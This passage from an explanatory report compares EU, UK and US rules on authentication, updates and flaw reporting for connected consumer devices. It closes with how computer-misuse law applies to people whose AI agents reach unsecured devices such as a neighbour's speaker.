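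Under NEK (2024), the Norwegian edition of the first standard, makers must control access to a device's security functions and to its use of the network, and generally have to authenticate anyone who reaches these over a network. NEK (2024) mentions the dispense button on a coffee machine as something the requirement doesn't cover. A speaker's volume control seems to be exempt too. The speaker's Wi-Fi settings are covered, and a command to fetch music from any internet address may be, since it makes the speaker use the network.

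Even for a protected function, a maker can leave out authentication if the product's purpose requires open access, or if the device's surroundings keep unauthorised people out. The second exception relies on the old assumption that the local network is safe. *Cybersecurity Under EN 18031* (Storhaug, 2026) argues that an ordinary home doesn't qualify, because owners give guests the Wi-Fi password and rarely track what they do with it. Storhaug works for Nemko, a testing company with an interest in strict assessments, but Kimwolf's spread through apps on guests' phones supports the argument.

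A maker could reply that knowing the Wi-Fi password is a form of authentication. The standard's guidance allows for this, but under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025), following the guidance doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies. A maker that relies on the Wi-Fi password is therefore taking a risk, but is not clearly breaking the law.

The Commission also objected to a note in the standard that lets users choose to have no password. A maker that offers this choice loses the presumption and must get an independent assessment. This is the closest the radio rules come to requiring a password. It applies only to products that need authentication, so a speaker covered by one of the exceptions is exempt.

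The TV box is a much clearer case. A product may ship with only the network services it needs for setup or basic operation exposed. A TV box doesn't need a debug interface for either, so a box with one open fails this requirement whether or not the interface has a password. Assessors can use a network scanner to look for services that the maker hasn't declared, but a maker assessing its own product may not search thoroughly.

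These tests cover the device but not the maker's servers, so a robot vacuum could pass all of them even if its cloud service were sending floor plans to strangers.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act will close several of these gaps. It covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a network, whether by radio or cable, in homes or factories. It also covers a maker's cloud service if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. Most of the requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre still gave December 2027 as the date for full compliance when it updated its page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* in September 2026.

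Under the Act, makers must provide "appropriate control mechanisms" against unauthorised access, such as authentication, and sell products with secure default settings. The open TV box would meet neither requirement, and a broker that gave customers each other's data would not meet the first. The speaker is harder to judge because makers apply the requirements according to their own risk assessments. A maker might argue that a stranger changing the song does little harm, but that argument would be weak if the speaker had a microphone or let anybody on the network replace its software.

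Makers will also have to fix flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The UK sets no minimum, so a British maker could comply by promising one month of updates, though it couldn't shorten that period after publishing it.

The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, the day the EU's reporting platform opened, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains in its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) that makers must report both flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues note in *Get Ready* (2026) that until then companies had mainly disclosed flaws voluntarily.

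A maker has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These duties also cover products sold before December 2027.

The reporting duty covers a flaw only if it is actively exploited, which under the Act means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused customer data, so it might not have had to report the Romo flaw even if the duty had been in force in February. Kimwolf's use of open debug interfaces would clearly have qualified, though makers of unbranded TV boxes seem unlikely to file reports.

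Reports of unfixed flaws would be useful to attackers, so a national response team that receives one can delay sharing it with teams in other countries on what the European Commission calls justified cybersecurity grounds.

### The American label

The main US measure for consumer devices is the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label that the government announced in 2023 but is not yet on products in shops. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, had connections to China. UL stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). In April, the FCC announced in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) that the ioXt Alliance would replace UL.

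The FCC now hopes labels will appear on products in 2027. But the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the agency still has to decide on the security requirements and how to test for them. The label will cover the app and the maker's servers as well as the device, so a good test could catch a flaw like the Romo's. Under the FCC's proposals, makers would renew their certification every three years, and cameras and baby monitors might face more frequent checks, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

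The US federal government is due to require the label before it is ready. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, a 2025 executive order makes it compulsory on connected products sold to the government after 4 January 2027. The FCC published its proposals on 23 November and is accepting replies to comments until 7 January, three days after the requirement is due to start.

Makers may also hesitate to join the FCC's labeling program because a label is a public claim about security. Wiley points out that the FCC has not protected participants from lawsuits if that claim proves wrong.

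California has required connected devices to have a "reasonable" security feature since 2020. For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, the law accepts a unique password or a forced password change at first use. It has no equivalent test for a speaker that takes commands only over the local Wi-Fi.

The FCC can also keep new products off the American market for national security reasons. In July 2026 it added foreign-made power inverters, humanoid robots and four-legged robots to its list of restricted equipment, as Agarwal (2026) reported in *The US government just blacklisted foreign-made robots and power inverters*. The restriction depends on where a product is made, so it would not affect an American-made robot with no authentication.

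### Enforcement

The UK can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The limit under the Cyber Resilience Act is €15 million or 2.5%. These fines matter to Samsung or Philips, but much less to a TV-box seller that can close and reopen under another name.

Regulators also have to find the devices, and governments struggle to track even their own. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined 22 federal agencies that should have listed their connected devices by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, 15 had a list, 11 were keeping it up to date, 10 had recorded all the required details, and only seven had done all three.

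Agencies need a waiver to buy certain devices that don't meet federal security standards, and no agency had reported a waiver. They may have bought only compliant devices, but an agency without a complete list of its devices can't be sure.

### What makers object to

Makers of cheap devices object to the cost of securing them. Suppose secure pairing costs $200,000 to develop. That adds 20 cents to each speaker if the company sells a million, but $100 if it sells 2,000. The objection is therefore reasonable for small makers, although many of them don't design their own electronics. Unofficial TV boxes, for example, share so few circuit board designs that one designer could fix a security flaw for many brands.

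Another objection is that authentication breaks compatibility with other companies' apps and hobbyists' software. Competing brands have agreed on a shared method in Matter, but that doesn't help with older products. The exception for functions that need open access would preserve compatibility, but if every maker claimed it for music playback, speakers would stay as open as they are now.

Owners can also get locked out. They forget passwords, and a device that checks logins through the maker's server may stop working when the server closes. EN 18031 suggests printing a unique password on the underside of the device, and a reset button can help an owner who has changed it and forgotten the new one. If a device limits failed logins, a stranger can lock the owner out by deliberately guessing wrong, and EN 18031 tells makers to guard against this too.

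In July 2026, according to GAO, attackers disrupted operations in the water sector by changing passwords to disconnect industrial controllers. A reset button is a poor remedy if someone has to drive an hour to a pumping station to press it.

A maker can require authentication and still let owners use any app or agent they choose, by giving them a credential that works only for their own devices. Some owners suspect that makers use security as an excuse to block software they don't like. DJI's security fix, for example, also cut off Azdoufal's app from his own vacuum.

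### Devices the rules miss

The new rules do little to protect devices people already own. The EU's main requirements won't apply to a TV box sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it. A maker may have to report an attack on an older box, but the Act doesn't require the maker to replace it.

Online marketplaces make the rules for new devices harder to enforce. The UK places duties on importers and distributors as well as makers, but if a customer orders directly from a seller abroad, there may be no British company to hold responsible. A 2025 law allows ministers to put duties on the marketplaces. The EU requires someone based in the EU to be responsible for radio equipment, though customs officers can't open every parcel to check.

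Products whose makers have gone out of business remain a problem under every regime, because fines can't make a defunct company issue updates. Companies still in business may also issue few updates, as Losty and colleagues found with Matter devices. This is legal under the British rules as long as the maker keeps the promise it published.

Industrial equipment has the least protection. The UK rules and the American label cover only consumer products, and the EU's radio rules don't apply to controllers connected by cable. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover new controllers, but not the old Modbus ones that many plants still use.

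### When the person running the agent breaks the law

An agent can't be prosecuted, so criminal law applies to the person who runs it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. Another provision covers commands that intentionally cause damage. The term "computer" is broad enough to include most connected devices.

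It is less clear whether someone can lack authorisation to access a device that requires no login. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates. A federal appeals court concluded in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from public web pages probably doesn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Someone accused of watching an open camera could cite that decision, but a family that forgets to secure a camera doesn't intend to make its footage public, as a company does when it publishes a web page.

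In 2012 a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer for his part in collecting the email addresses of about 114,000 iPad users from an AT&T server that required no password. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether using the open server was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if they bypass no security measure. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right. A camera's lack of protection is therefore no defence in itself, and the outcome of a trial would probably depend on what the person knew. A narrower EU directive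 from 2013 requires countries to criminalise unauthorised access only where the intruder gets past a security measure, though countries may go further.

Because these offences depend on intent or knowledge, a user isn't automatically guilty of one when an agent makes a mistake. Someone who asks for music in the study and later learns that the agent used a neighbour's speaker probably hasn't committed an offence. If the agent reports that the speaker seems to be a neighbour's and the user tells it to carry on, the user can no longer claim not to have known. A log of the agent's actions could help either side in court.

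Researchers who look for open devices have limited protection. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and companies can still sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as passed, has no defence for such research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

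Researchers can avoid most of the risk by testing devices they own, but a cloud service may unexpectedly send them other people's data. If that happens, they would be safer keeping only enough of it to demonstrate the flaw, because copying thousands of strangers' floor plans would make it harder to argue that they acted in good faith.
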